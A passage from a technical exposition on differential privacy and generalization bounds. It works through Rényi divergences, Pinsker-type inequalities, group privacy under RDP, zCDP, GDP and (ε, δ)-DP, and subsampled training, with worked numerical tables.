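Randomized response with p = 0.75 provides a check on the bound. The ratio is either 3 or 1/3, so M = log 3. At α = 1/2, a(3) = 1.296 and b(3) = 0.268, so c is about 2.42. The divergence of order 1/2 is 0.288, and multiplying it by c gives an upper bound of 0.696 on the KL divergence, whose true value is 0.549.

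The Rényi divergence adds nothing in this example, because such a limit for all neighbours is pure M-DP, and the earlier bound M · tanh(M/2) is exact here. The bound c · D_α is better when large ratios are possible but rare, as in two of the mechanisms below.

| Mechanism | M | c at order 1/2 | D_(1/2) | c · D_(1/2) | M · tanh(M/2) | True KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized response, p = 0.75 | 1.10 | 2.42 | 0.288 | 0.696 | 0.549 | 0.549 |
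| The same, but silent 99% of the time | 1.10 | 2.42 | 0.0027 | 0.0065 | 0.549 | 0.0055 |
| Average with Gaussian noise, clamped to [0,1] | 10 | 9.12 | 0.0025 | 0.023 | 10 | 0.005 |

In the last row, the data holder replaces outputs below 0 with 0 and outputs above 1 with 1. This bounds the ratio, but only by about e^10, and a pure-DP guarantee with ε = 10 is almost meaningless. The bound becomes useful when combined with the small divergence of order 1/2. For large M, c grows only in proportion to M, although the ratio grows exponentially.

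### Bounding total variation instead

A generalization bound for a bounded loss does not need the KL divergence at all. Total variation distance is enough, and every positive order controls it. For 0 < α ≤ 1, van Erven and Harremoës give a generalized form of Pinsker's inequality, which they credit to Gilardoni:

TV(P, Q) ≤ √(D_α(P‖Q) / (2α)).

(They define total variation as twice the distance used here, so their constant differs.) At α = 1 this is the ordinary Pinsker inequality. The bound necessarily becomes useless as α approaches 0, because the divergence of order 0 depends only on which outputs are possible. That divergence is zero for the Gaussian noisy average, even though neighbouring datasets have different output distributions.

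The earlier argument about replacing one record leads from here to generalization. If W_i′ is the output after a fresh record replaces Z_i, then

E[gen(W, S)] = (1/N) · Σ_i E[ℓ(W_i′, Z_i) − ℓ(W, Z_i)].

In each term, W and W_i′ come from neighbouring datasets. For a loss in [0,1], replacing one output distribution by the other changes the expected loss by at most their total variation distance. If D_α ≤ ε for all neighbouring datasets, then

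|E[gen(W, S)]| ≤ √(ε/(2α)).

At α = 1 this is the earlier bound √(2σ²ε) with σ = 1/2. The argument does not use mutual information, so it holds even when KL divergences are infinite.

For Gaussian noise, D_α is proportional to α, so ε/(2α) is the same at every order. The noisy average has ε = 0.0025 at order 1/2, and the bound on its generalization error is 0.05, the same as with the KL divergence. The bound is also tighter than the one obtained by first bounding the KL divergence by c · D_α. For a loss in [0,1], that route gives √(cε/2), which is larger because c is always above 1/α. An analyst needs it only where the KL divergence itself matters, for example to bound I(S;W).

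At order 1/2 there is a slightly sharper inequality. Write B for the overlap ∫ √(pq). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

TV = ½ ∫ |√p − √q| · (√p + √q) ≤ ½ · √((2 − 2B)(2 + 2B)) = √(1 − B²),

and B² is e^(−D_(1/2)). This bound never exceeds 1. The table compares both bounds at order 1/2 with the true distance between neighbours.

| Mechanism | D_(1/2) | √D_(1/2) | √(1 − B²) | √(KL/2) | True TV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
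| Average with Gaussian noise | 0.0025 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.040 |
| Average with uniform noise | 0.059 | 0.242 | 0.239 | ∞ | 0.029 |
| Randomized response, p = 0.75 | 0.288 | 0.536 | 0.500 | 0.524 | 0.500 |
| One record published, δ = 0.01 | 0.020 | 0.142 | 0.141 | ∞ | 0.010 |

Randomized response attains the sharper bound, and its divergence of order 1/2 can take any positive value as p varies. So no better bound on total variation is possible from this divergence alone.

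### The counterexample again

For the mechanism that publishes one record with probability 0.01, the bound on the expected generalization error is 0.142. This bound is finite, unlike any based on the KL divergence, but very loose. The output depends on only one of the N records, so all but one of the terms in the sum above are zero, and the expected error is at most 0.01/N.

A fairer test is the algorithm that publishes each record independently with probability 0.01. Changing one record affects only one part of the output, so the overlap is still 0.99 and the divergence of order 1/2 is still 0.020. Suppose a lookup table returns the diagnosis of any patient whose record was published and flips a coin for everyone else. It is wrong for 49.5% of its training patients on average and for 50% of new ones, so its expected generalization error is 0.005, regardless of N. The total variation distance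 bounds this error by 0.01, and the divergence of order 1/2 bounds it by 0.142.

The choice of order matters little here. Skew symmetry makes the bound the same at orders α and 1 − α. For this algorithm, the bound is smallest at order 1/2, and it is 0.236 at orders 0.1 and 0.9.

Most of the loss comes from the square root in Pinsker's inequality. If the analyst knows the total variation distance, she should use it directly. Small total variation also implies a small D_α, because p^α q^(1−α) is never below the smaller of p and q. The overlap is therefore at least 1 − TV, so

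D_α ≤ (1/(1−α)) · log(1/(1 − TV)),

and the mechanism that publishes one record attains this bound. At any fixed order between 0 and 1, then, the divergence between neighbours is small exactly when the total variation distance is small. That is also why no such order can control the KL divergence: the total variation distance can't do it either.

Rényi divergences are still useful for combining many releases, because their ε values add up below order one just as they do above it. For the earlier release of ten noisy averages, adding total variation distances gives a bound of 0.40. Adding the divergences of order 1/2 gives 0.025, which Pinsker's inequality converts to a bound of 0.158. The true total variation distance is 0.126.

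These results cover only the expected error. The bound by Esposito and colleagues on the probability of a large gap falls exponentially with N for a fixed divergence of order above 1. No order below 1 can give such a bound. For example, the earlier algorithm that publishes a lookup table in 1% of runs has a divergence of 0.020 at order 1/2, but the large gap in those runs does not shrink with N.

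### Bounds in terms of Rényi information

When the loss is unbounded, a small total variation distance is not enough to bound the generalization error, because a rare change in the output can change the loss by a large amount. Aminian and co-authors handle some unbounded losses by using a Rényi divergence to measure the dependence between the output and each record.

Let P be the joint distribution of W and Z_i, and let Q be the product of their marginals. The α-Rényi information I_α(W; Z_i) is D_α(P‖Q), which becomes the ordinary mutual information at α = 1. Suppose the loss is σ-sub-Gaussian under Q and κ-sub-Gaussian under P, for every record. Then, as Aminian, Masiha and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Algorithm Generalization Error Bounds via Auxiliary Distributions*, prove for every order 0 < α < 1,

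|E[gen(W, S)]| ≤ (1/N) · Σ_i √(2(ασ² + (1−α)κ²) · I_α(W; Z_i) / α).

Their table of definitions lists P and Q in the reverse order. The formula here uses the order that leads to the mutual-information bound as α approaches 1. For a bounded loss, the difference in order is harmless because σ and κ are equal and skew symmetry only exchanges α with 1 − α.

A short proof starts from the variational formula of Birrell and colleagues, which extends the Donsker–Varadhan inequality to Rényi divergences. For 0 < α < 1 and any bounded function g, it implies

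D_α(P‖Q) ≥ −(α/(1−α)) · log E_P[e^(−(1−α)g)] − log E_Q[e^(αg)].

This follows from applying Hölder's inequality to p^α q^(1−α) written as (p · e^(−(1−α)g))^α · (q · e^(αg))^(1−α), where the exponentials cancel. The result extends to unbounded g as long as both expectations are finite.

Now let g = λℓ for a real number λ, and write Δ for the difference between the expected losses under P and Q. The two sub-Gaussian conditions bound the two exponential averages, which leaves

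D_α(P‖Q) ≥ αλΔ − (αλ²/2) · (ασ² + (1−α)κ²).

Choosing the best λ and solving for Δ gives the bound for one record, and averaging over the records gives the theorem. For the indicator of an event, σ and κ are at most 1/2, and the same calculation proves the generalized Pinsker inequality.

Aminian and colleagues instead compare P and Q each to a third distribution, and bound each difference by a KL divergence. The best choice of third distribution has a density proportional to p^α q^(1−α). It assigns probability only to outcomes that are possible under both P and Q, so both KL divergences can be finite even when KL(P‖Q) is infinite.

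The condition under P is necessary, although Xu and Raginsky's theorem doesn't require it. For example, suppose an algorithm publishes each record with probability 0.01, and the loss is 0 for published records and K for all others. With continuous data, a new record is never on the published list, so under Q the loss is always K and σ is 0. The training loss is 0 for 1% of records on average, so the expected generalization error is 0.01K, which can be arbitrarily large. Under P the loss varies, with κ of about 0.33K, and the theorem at order 1/2 gives a bound of 0.065K.

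*Bounds on the Excess Minimum Risk via Generalized Information Divergence Measures* (2025), a follow-up on a related prediction problem, also assumes sub-Gaussian behaviour under both distributions. It lets the sub-Gaussian parameter depend on the value of the conditioning variable, whereas Aminian and colleagues use constants.

### What a guarantee between neighbours adds

If D_α between the output distributions on neighbouring datasets is at most ε, the Rényi information is also at most ε. For α ≤ 1, D_α is jointly convex, so the divergence between two mixtures with the same weights is at most the average divergence between their components. Given that record i has the value Z_i = z, the output distribution is a mixture over the other records. The overall output distribution is a mixture over the other records and a fresh value z′ of record i. If we pair the components that have the same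 other records, each pair comes from neighbouring datasets, so the divergence between the mixtures is at most ε. Averaging the overlap integrals over z then gives I_α(W; Z_i) ≤ ε.

For a loss in [0,1], the theorem gives |E[gen(W, S)]| ≤ √(ε/(2α)), the same bound as the total variation argument. Aminian and colleagues also prove a version for bounded losses directly from the generalized Pinsker inequality. That version includes α = 1, but neither version covers orders above 1.

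The information-based form is tighter when the analyst knows more than ε. With 1,000 fair coin flips and Gaussian noise, the Rényi information of order 1/2 between the noisy average and any one flip is about 0.00018, because the other 999 flips add to the noise that hides it. This gives a bound of 0.013 instead of 0.05. Mutual information with a single record also gives 0.013, so the lower order has no advantage when everything is close to Gaussian.

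Aminian and colleagues stress that their bounds can be finite even when the output is a deterministic function of a record, where the mutual information may be infinite. The bounds are not finite in every such case. If an algorithm always publishes a continuous record exactly, the joint distribution and the product of the marginals do not overlap, and the Rényi information is infinite at every order. If it publishes the record only when the value is among the lowest 1% of the population, the two distributions overlap and the Rényi information of order 1/2 is 0.030.

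They also give a bound based on the Jensen–Shannon information, the average of the KL divergences of P and Q from an even mixture of the two. For a loss in [0,1], the bound is the square root of twice this information, and it is always finite because the information is at most log 2. For the algorithm that publishes each record with probability 0.01, the information is 0.0069 and the bound is 0.118, somewhat better than the 0.142 from order 1/2. For an algorithm that publishes everything, the bound is 1.18, which is uninformative because the generalization gap can't exceed 1.

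## Group privacy: datasets that differ in several records

The guarantees so far concern datasets that differ in one record. Group privacy is the weaker guarantee they imply for datasets that differ in k records. Mironov gives two reasons to care about it. Family members who answer the same health survey share much of their medical history, so one person's data may influence more than one record. Data preparation can also copy one person's information into several records before the private algorithm runs. A third reason comes from generalization theory, where bounds that shrink with N compare each dataset with a representative that may differ from it in many records.

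The arguments below all use a chain of datasets S_0, S_1, …, S_k in which each differs from the next in one record. P_i denotes the output distribution on S_i.

### Pure differential privacy

Under ε-DP, the probability of any event grows by at most a factor of e^ε at each step of the chain. After k steps the factor is at most e^(kε), so the algorithm satisfies kε-DP for groups of k records.

Laplace noise reaches this limit. The Laplace version of the noisy average has ε = 0.141, and its largest log-ratio for eight changed records is 8 · 0.141 = 1.13. Randomized response about a single yes-or-no fact does not reach the limit, because it has only two possible output distributions and its largest log-ratio stays at ε however many records change.

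The KL divergence grows faster with the group size k than the largest log-ratio does. Replacing ε with kε in the earlier tanh bound gives kε · tanh(kε/2), which is close to k²ε²/2 when kε is small. For Laplace noise, the bound rises from 0.010 for one record to 0.58 for eight. Dwork and Rothblum note that the expected privacy loss of a group grows roughly with the square of its size.

### Why Rényi divergences do not add up along a chain

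The privacy loss itself is additive, since log(P_0/P_2) = log(P_0/P_1) + log(P_1/P_2). The KL divergence averages both terms under P_0:

KL(P_0‖P_2) = KL(P_0‖P_1) + E_(P_0)[log(P_1/P_2)].

If the outputs came from P_1, the last term would be KL(P_1‖P_2). It can be larger because the outputs come from P_0, which can put more probability than P_1 on outputs where P_1/P_2 is large. For the noisy average, the last term is up to 0.015, three times the KL divergence between neighbours. This brings the total for two changed records to as much as 0.02, whereas a triangle inequality would allow only 0.01.

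A guarantee at order 1 alone, which bounds the KL divergence between neighbours, gives no bound on the KL divergence between datasets that differ in two records. Suppose an algorithm raises an alarm with probability 0.001 on S_0, 0.001 · e^(−10) on S_1, and roughly e^(−220,000) on S_2. The KL divergence between neighbours is at most 0.01 in both directions, because the alarm is so rare on S_0 and S_1 that even a huge log-ratio adds little to the average. From S_0 to S_2 the divergence is about 220, because an alarm with probability 0.001 now has a log-ratio of 220,000. Making the alarm on S_0 rarer and adjusting the other two probabilities can make this divergence arbitrarily large while the divergence between neighbours stays below 0.01.

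### A weak triangle inequality

Orders above 1 control the rare outputs that cause this problem. Mironov proves an inequality that resembles the triangle inequality but requires higher orders on the right-hand side. Let α > 1, and let u and v be numbers above 1 with 1/u + 1/v = 1. For any distributions P, Q and R,

D_α(P‖Q) ≤ ((α − 1/u)/(α − 1)) · D_(uα)(P‖R) + D_β(R‖Q), where β = v(α − 1/u).

The proof inserts R into the integral that defines the divergence:

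∫ P^α Q^(1−α) = ∫ [P^α R^(−(α−1/u))] · [R^(α−1/u) Q^(1−α)].

Hölder's inequality bounds this by the product of two factors:

(∫ P^(uα) R^(1−uα))^(1/u) · (∫ R^β Q^(1−β))^(1/v).

The exponents match because v(α−1) = β − 1. By the definition of the Rényi divergence, the left factor equals exp((α − 1/u) · D_(uα)(P‖R)). The right factor equals exp(((β−1)/v) · D_β(R‖Q)), which is exp((α−1) · D_β(R‖Q)). Taking logarithms and dividing by α − 1 gives the result.

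The choice of u decides which of the two divergences needs the higher order. As u falls towards 1, the inequality becomes

D_α(P‖Q) ≤ D_α(P‖R) + D_∞(R‖Q).

This is an ordinary sum that keeps the order α, but the step from R to Q must satisfy pure differential privacy. If both steps have only finite-order guarantees, u = 2 is a convenient compromise, which gives orders 2α and 2α − 1 on the right-hand side.

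### Doubling the distance

To get from one record to two, Mironov applies the inequality with u = 2 and the order α/2 on the left. If P and Q are the output distributions on datasets that differ in two records, and R is the distribution on a dataset between them, then

D_(α/2)(P‖Q) ≤ ((α−1)/(α−2)) · D_α(P‖R) + D_(α−1)(R‖Q).

An (α, ε)-RDP mechanism has both divergences on the right at or below ε. For α ≥ 4 the fraction is at most 3/2, so the sum is at most 2.5ε, which Mironov rounds up to 3ε. Repeating the step c times doubles the distance c times. His result is that, for α ≥ 2^(c+1), an (α, ε)-RDP mechanism satisfies

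(α/2^c, 3^c · ε)-RDP for datasets at distance 2^c.

The condition on α ensures that the order is still at least 4 before the last doubling.

Most of the slack comes from rounding each factor up to 3. The exact factor for a doubling that starts at order β is 2 + 1/(β−2), which is close to 2 for large β. For three doublings starting at order 16, the factors are 2.07, 2.17 and 2.5, and their product is 11.2 instead of 27. The table shows both versions of the bound for an analyst who knows only that the noisy average is (16, 0.08)-RDP.

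| Records changed | Remaining order | Mironov's bound | With exact factors | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.16 | 0.90 | 0.64 |

For a group of k = 2^c records, Mironov's factor 3^c is about k^1.58. This bound uses a factor of 3 for each doubling of the group size. The exact factors approach 2 quickly as the order rises, so their product never exceeds 1.45k. For Gaussian noise the true factor is exactly k, because the divergence grows by a factor of k² at a fixed order but is also proportional to the order, which has fallen by a factor of k.

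The loss of order is harder to avoid. Three doublings of the group size reduce a guarantee at order 16 to one at order 2, and a fourth would require a starting order of at least 32. For a starting order α, this method therefore covers groups of at most α/2 records, and a group size that is not a power of two has to be rounded up to the next power of two.

### The k² rule for zCDP

A mechanism with a bound at every order does not run out. In ρ-zCDP, where D_α ≤ ρα for all α > 1, Bun and Steinke choose a different u at each step of the chain. Their version of the weak triangle inequality is

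D_α(P‖Q) ≤ (kα/(kα−1)) · D_γ(P‖R) + D_(kα)(R‖Q), where γ = (kα−1)/(k−1).

They use it to prove by induction that the divergence at distance k is at most k²ρα. Assume the claim for k − 1 records, and let R be the output distribution on a dataset that differs from P's dataset in k − 1 records and from Q's dataset in one. The first divergence on the right is then at most (k−1)²ργ = (k−1)ρ(kα−1), and multiplying by kα/(kα−1) gives k(k−1)ρα. The second divergence is at most kρα, so the sum is at most k²ρα.

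A ρ-zCDP mechanism is k²ρ-zCDP for groups of k records. For example, the noisy average is 0.005-zCDP for one record and 0.32-zCDP for groups of eight. Gaussian noise attains this bound at every order, so the bound cannot be improved. Dwork and Rothblum had earlier proved a nearly tight bound for their own definition, but it has an extra factor that tends to 1 only if the group is small enough.

The induction gives looser bounds for other curves. Bun and Steinke also consider mechanisms with D_α ≤ ξ + ρα, for which the constant ξ grows to ξ · k · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k). Pure ε-DP is the case ξ = ε and ρ = 0. At k = 8, the induction gives a bound of about 21.7ε, whereas multiplying the probability ratios along the chain gives 8ε.

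### Dependent records

The k² rule also extends the chain-rule argument for mutual information to data that are not fully independent. Suppose the N = 1,000 records come from 250 independent households of four. The earlier bound I(S;W) ≤ Nρ is no longer valid, because it requires independent records. Bun and Steinke treat each independent group of ℓ records as a unit, and for m such groups they obtain

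I(S;W) ≤ mρℓ².

For the noisy average, this is 250 · 0.005 · 16 = 20, compared with 5 for independent records. Xu and Raginsky's theorem, applied to households instead of records, bounds the expected generalization error by √(2 · 0.25 · 20/250) = 0.20. The bound was 0.05 with independent records, so it grows in proportion to household size.

In the extreme case, all N records depend on each other, and I(S;W) ≤ ρN². This bound also limits what a zCDP algorithm can do. Suppose the data are N copies of one record, drawn uniformly from T possible values. An algorithm that accurately reports which values occur in the data must reveal the record, which takes log T nats of information. N must therefore be at least √(log T/ρ), so a million possible values and ρ = 0.005 require at least 53 records. Bun and Steinke show that (ε, δ)-DP algorithms can solve this kind of problem with a number of records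 that does not depend on T, because their protection for groups fails at smaller group sizes.

### GDP and (ε, δ)-DP

Under μ-GDP, as Dong and colleagues define it, an attacker with false-alarm rate a detects a changed record with probability at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(a) + μ). Group privacy follows from applying this bound repeatedly along a sequence of datasets S_0, S_1, …, S_k, each differing from the previous one in a single record. The detection rate for S_1 becomes the false-alarm rate when S_1 is compared with S_2, so the limit after two steps is Φ(Φ⁻¹(a) + 2μ). After k steps it is Φ(Φ⁻¹(a) + kμ), which is the bound that defines kμ-GDP.

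The noisy average is 0.1-GDP for one record and 0.8-GDP for eight. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the attacker's best detection rate rises from 6.1% for one changed record to 20% for eight. The 0.8-GDP guarantee agrees with the k² rule, because it implies zCDP with ρ = 0.8²/2 = 0.32, which is 8² times the one-record value of 0.005.

Under (ε, δ)-DP, each step of the chain multiplies the earlier δ terms by e^ε and adds a new one. For k records the guarantee is (kε, δ_k)-DP with

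δ_k = δ · (1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε)) = δ · (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1).

Dwork and Rothblum call this exponential increase in the failure probability troubling. For the noisy average, the pair (ε, δ) = (0.34, 0.00001) becomes (2.72, 0.00035) at k = 8. The exact δ at that ε is 0.00025, so the formula overstates δ only a little for eight records. From k = 32 onwards, the formula gives a δ above 1, so it provides no information. Under the GDP guarantee, the attacker still has a 6% chance of missing 32 changed records at the same false-alarm rate.

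Bun and Steinke point out that (ε, δ)-DP in general stops protecting groups at a size of about log(1/δ)/ε. For example, an algorithm can hide a rare diagnosis with probability near 1 when only one patient has it, and publish it with probability near 1 once enough patients do. This explains how (ε, δ)-DP algorithms avoid the lower bound on N above.

### What one order implies about the KL divergence

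A generalization bound may need only the KL divergence at distance k. Keeping a high order at every step is then wasteful, and the weak triangle inequality has a more useful limit. Setting α = 1 on the left of Bun and Steinke's version, and renaming k as α, gives

KL(P‖R) ≤ (α/(α−1)) · KL(P‖Q) + D_α(Q‖R).

The Donsker–Varadhan inequality from the generalization proof gives this directly. With g = (α−1) · log(Q/R), it yields

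(α−1) · E_P[log(Q/R)] ≤ KL(P‖Q) + (α−1) · D_α(Q‖R).

Dividing by α − 1 and adding KL(P‖Q) to both sides completes the proof, because KL(P‖R) = KL(P‖Q) + E_P[log(Q/R)].

Now follow the chain one record at a time. If the mechanism is (α, ε)-RDP, each new record multiplies the previous KL bound by α/(α−1) and adds ε. Starting from zero, the bound after k records is

KL(P_0‖P_k) ≤ (α−1) · ε · [(α/(α−1))^k − 1].

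As α tends to infinity, this bound tends to kε, the value that pure ε-DP gives without the tanh refinement. At a finite order, the bound is close to kε while k is much smaller than α, and grows exponentially after that. Unlike Mironov's doubling, it holds for every k and every order above 1.

| Records changed | KL bound from (16, 0.08)-RDP | True KL, noisy average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.005 |
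| 2 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| 8 | 0.81 | 0.32 |
| 32 | 8.3 | 5.1 |
| 128 | 4,600 | 82 |

At k = 8, the recursion bounds the KL divergence by 0.81. Mironov's doubling gives 2.16, which also bounds the KL divergence because Rényi divergence never decreases as its order increases. Starting the recursion from the sharper one-record bound of 0.0097, which uses both directions of the guarantee, lowers the 0.81 to 0.70.

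When the whole RDP curve is known, changing the order at each step can tighten the bound further. For ρ-zCDP, if the bound at distance j is j²ρ, then using order j + 1 for the next record gives a bound of ((j+1)/j) · j²ρ + (j+1)ρ = (j+1)²ρ. The recursion therefore reproduces the k² rule and gives the exact value of 0.32 for the noisy average.

### The exponential growth is real

No cleverer proof could remove the exponential growth from a guarantee at a single order. To see this at order 2, take datasets of zeros and ones and a mechanism that answers yes with probability

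p_i = ε · e^(−2^i)

when the dataset contains i ones, with ε ≤ 1. Each additional one squares the small factor e^(−2^i), so yes quickly becomes extremely rare.

For datasets with i and i + 1 ones, the expectation inside the divergence of order 2 is

1 + (p_i − p_(i+1))² / (p_(i+1) · (1 − p_(i+1))).

Let x = e^(−2^i), so that p_i = εx and p_(i+1) = εx². The fraction becomes ε(1−x)²/(1−εx²). Since ε ≤ 1, this is at most ε(1−x)/(1+x), which is at most ε. With p_i and p_(i+1) swapped, the fraction is εx(1−x)²/(1−εx), which is at most ε/4. Since log(1+ε) ≤ ε, the mechanism satisfies (2, ε)-RDP.

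Between the datasets with no ones and with k ones, the log-ratio for the answer yes is 2^k − 1. The answer has probability ε/e on the dataset without ones, and the answer no lowers the KL divergence by at most ε/e. Hence

KL(P_0‖P_k) ≥ (ε/e) · (2^k − 2).

For k changed records, the upper bound at order 2 is ε · (2^k − 1), which for large k is only about e times the lower bound. With ε = 0.01 and eight changed records, the true divergence is at least 0.93 and at most 2.55.

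Replacing 2^i by (α/(α−1))^i in the exponent gives an analogous mechanism for any other order α, if ε is small enough. Its KL divergence grows by a factor of nearly α/(α−1) per record once k is large. These mechanisms are artificial, and with Gaussian noise the divergence grows only quadratically. But an analyst who knows only one pair (α, ε) cannot rule them out. In the example for order 2, a check at order 3 would reveal the problem, because the divergence between neighbours at that order keeps growing with the number of ones.

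### Orders below one

For orders below one, the KL divergence can already be infinite between neighbours, so group privacy has to go through total variation distance. Total variation obeys the ordinary triangle inequality. Together with the earlier bound for one record, a guarantee D_α ≤ ε with 0 < α < 1 gives

TV(P_0, P_k) ≤ k · √(ε/(2α)).

This step does not lower the Rényi order, and the bound grows only linearly in k, although it is uninformative once the right-hand side reaches 1. For the Gaussian noisy average at k = 8, the bound is 0.40 and the true distance is 0.31.

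With uniform noise, the triangle inequality for total variation distance is exact. Changing one record shifts the interval of possible outputs by up to 2.9% of its length, and changing eight shifts it by up to 23%. These percentages are also the total variation distances. An analyst who knows only the divergence of order 1/2 gets a much looser bound. The sharper one-record bound from that divergence was 0.239, and adding it once for each changed record gives a total above 1 from the fifth record on, which is uninformative because total variation distance never exceeds 1.

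For mechanisms with smooth noise, order 1/2 allows a small improvement. Let B be the overlap ∫ √(pq) between neighbours. The quantity √(1 − B) is proportional to the Euclidean distance between the functions √p and √q, so it obeys the triangle inequality too. If B_k is the overlap at distance k, then

1 − B_k ≤ k² · (1 − B).

At k = 8, this gives an upper bound of 0.167 on the noisy average's divergence of order 1/2, close to the true value of 0.16. The bound therefore grows quadratically with k below order one, as in zCDP, at least while k²(1 − B) is small.

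### Group privacy in subsampled training

Noisy stochastic gradient descent uses a random batch at each step, so most members of a group do not affect that step. A general conversion of the privacy guarantee from one record to m records does not account for this. In *Calibrating Noise for Group Privacy in Subsampled Mechanisms*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2025) analyse the batches directly.

Suppose each record enters the batch independently with probability q. The number j of group members in the batch then has a binomial distribution with mean mq. For m = 100 and q = 0.01, a batch contains at most four of the hundred in 99.7% of cases. Let ε_j be the RDP parameter at order α for datasets that differ in j records, without subsampling. Jiang and colleagues prove that the subsampled step satisfies RDP for groups of m records with

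ε = (1/(α−1)) · log Σ_j C(m, j) · q^j · (1−q)^(m−j) · e^((α−1)ε_j),

where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j of the m records. For Gaussian noise of scale ν, ε_j is αj²/(2ν²).

The proof for replaced records pairs batches drawn from the same random positions in both datasets, so the two batches in a pair differ in j records. Both output distributions are mixtures over these batches with the same weights. Since x^α y^(1−α) is jointly convex, the expectation inside the Rényi divergence of the mixtures is at most the average of the corresponding expectations for the pairs.

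Jiang and colleagues compare this bound with Mironov's conversion on three image datasets (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10), using logistic regression and convolutional networks. They fix the group guarantee at ε = 4 and δ = 0.00001 and vary the group size from 8 to 64. The two methods give similar test accuracy for groups of up to 16 records. From 32 records on, the new bound allows clearly better models, while Mironov's conversion requires so much noise that the convolutional network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls to about 10%, the level of random guessing. In several settings, the new bound requires less than a tenth of the noise that Mironov's conversion does.

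They also prove that the saving in ε grows as m^0.58 when the noise scale is proportional to m and mq exceeds 1. Mironov's factor, m^1.58, is larger than m by the same factor of m^0.58. The exact doubling factors never exceed 1.45m, so an analyst could obtain this saving, up to a constant, by leaving out Mironov's rounding.

One example of the comparison is a single training step with m = 64, q = 0.01, ν = 30 and order 4, on datasets that differ by 64 additional records. The conversion starts from the one-record guarantee at order 256, where ε is 0.0000143.

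| Method | ε at order 4 for 64 records |
|---|---|
| Mironov's doubling | 0.0104 |
| Bound by Jiang and colleagues | 0.0023 |
| Doubling with exact factors | 0.0011 |
| True value for a hard pair of datasets | 0.0009 |

Jiang and colleagues prove their lower bound with a hard pair of datasets, one containing only zeros and the other containing the same zeros plus 64 ones. Their upper bound is more than twice the true divergence for this pair because it depends mainly on the average of j², where j is the number of group members in a batch. That average is 1.04, while the true divergence depends mainly on the square of the average of j, which is 0.41. The two quantities are nearly equal only if a typical batch contains many group members. For a single record, the upper bound shrinks in proportion to the sampling rate q, although sharper analyses give q². The proof of tightness allows an additive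 constant, so it is uninformative when ε is about 0.001 per step.

Their formula has practical advantages over doubling. It works for any group size and does not need a guarantee at order 256, which is beyond the orders that common software libraries usually track (up to about 100). It also applies to Laplace noise, randomized response and the integer-valued noise used in federated learning, where several parties train a model without pooling their data. Schuchardt and colleagues developed an approach at the same time that integrates over the full mixture densities. Jiang and colleagues object that these integrals need a separate analysis for each mechanism and become numerically unstable for large groups.

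Jiang and colleagues computed lower bounds showing that, even with subsampling, the noise must grow in proportion to the size of the group being protected. They suggest looking for a weaker definition of group privacy.

### Stronger protection for members of larger groups

A 2026 result uses the k² rule to answer a question about a different kind of group. A histogram divides people into fixed categories, such as towns, and publishes a noisy count for each. The same amount of noise causes a small relative error for a city and a large one for a village. Pujol and Desfontaines had asked whether adding more noise to larger counts could give the people in them stronger privacy.

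Fitzsimons (2026), in *Better Privacy Guarantees for Larger Groups*, determines how much stronger the privacy guarantee can become as a group grows. He requires that when one person is added to or removed from a category of n people, the Rényi divergence between the two output distributions satisfies D_α ≤ α · v(n) at every order α and in both directions, where v never increases with n. The expected error must also stay below a fixed fraction r of the count, with 0 < r < 1. (At a count of zero, he allows an absolute error of r, since expected error cannot be negative.) The best possible v(n) then falls in proportion to 1/n².

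The mechanism that achieves this adds a constant to the count, takes the logarithm, and then adds Gaussian noise. One more person changes log n by about 1/n, and the zCDP parameter of Gaussian noise is proportional to the square of the change. With a constant of 1 and noise set so that the expected error is at most 10% of any positive count (about 5% for large counts), v(n) is 0.00013 for a category of 1,000 people, 0.013 for 100, 1.2 for 10, and 61 for a single person. Members of very small categories therefore get almost no protection.

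Adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation rn directly to the count would be simpler but does not satisfy the definition. The unequal variances make one of the divergences infinite at high orders, as in the earlier example of data-dependent noise. For n = 100, this happens from order 51 on.

To prove that no mechanism can beat 1/n², Fitzsimons compares a count of n with a larger count m that is a fixed multiple of n. Accurate estimates must tell the two apart, so the total variation distance between their output distributions is at least (1−r)/2. By Pinsker's inequality, their KL divergence is then at least (1−r)²/2. The k² rule limits the same divergence to (m−n)² · v(n), since every step between the two counts costs at most v(n). Together these give

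v(n) ≥ (1−r)² / (2(m−n)²),

and m − n is proportional to n. A sharper argument that compares many counts at once narrows the remaining gap. For large counts and small r, the best v(n) lies between 0.106/(r²n²) and 0.318/(r²n²).

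## Covering the space of datasets: bounds that shrink with sample size

The one-record bound √(2σ²ε) does not fall as the dataset grows, because an algorithm like the randomized lookup table can store a little information about every record. But a table with only two or a hundred entries cannot store 10,000 records separately. In 2021, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues used this limit to derive bounds that tend to zero as the number of records N grows, even at a fixed level of privacy.

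These bounds assume that each record takes one of finitely many values, which form a set 𝒵, and that the algorithm ignores the order of the records. The algorithm then depends only on how often each value occurs. These counts add up to N, so K = |𝒵| − 1 of them are enough to describe the dataset. For records that are 0 or 1, K is 1 and the number of ones is enough.

### A reference distribution

Write P_s for the output distribution on a dataset s. For any distribution Q that does not depend on the dataset,

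I(S;W) ≤ average over s of KL(P_s‖Q).

The right-hand side exceeds the mutual information by the KL divergence of the overall output distribution from Q, which is never negative. The smaller this divergence, the tighter the bound, and Q may depend on the unknown data distribution.

Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues choose R representative datasets s_1, …, s_R and let Q be the even mixture of their output distributions. The density of Q is then at least 1/R times that of any P_(s_i), so log(P_s/Q) is at most log(P_s/P_(s_i)) + log R. Averaging under P_s gives the mixture lemma:

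KL(P_s‖Q) ≤ min_i KL(P_s‖P_(s_i)) + log R.

More representatives make the first term smaller and the second larger.

### Counting datasets

The simplest choice makes every dataset a representative, so that the first term is zero. There are |𝒵|^N possible sequences of records, but many share the same counts. The number of different count vectors is the binomial coefficient C(N+K, K), which is at most (N+1)^K. Information theorists call this way of grouping sequences the method of types. It gives

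I(S;W) ≤ K log(N+1) and |E[gen(W, S)]| ≤ √(2σ² K log(N+1) / N).

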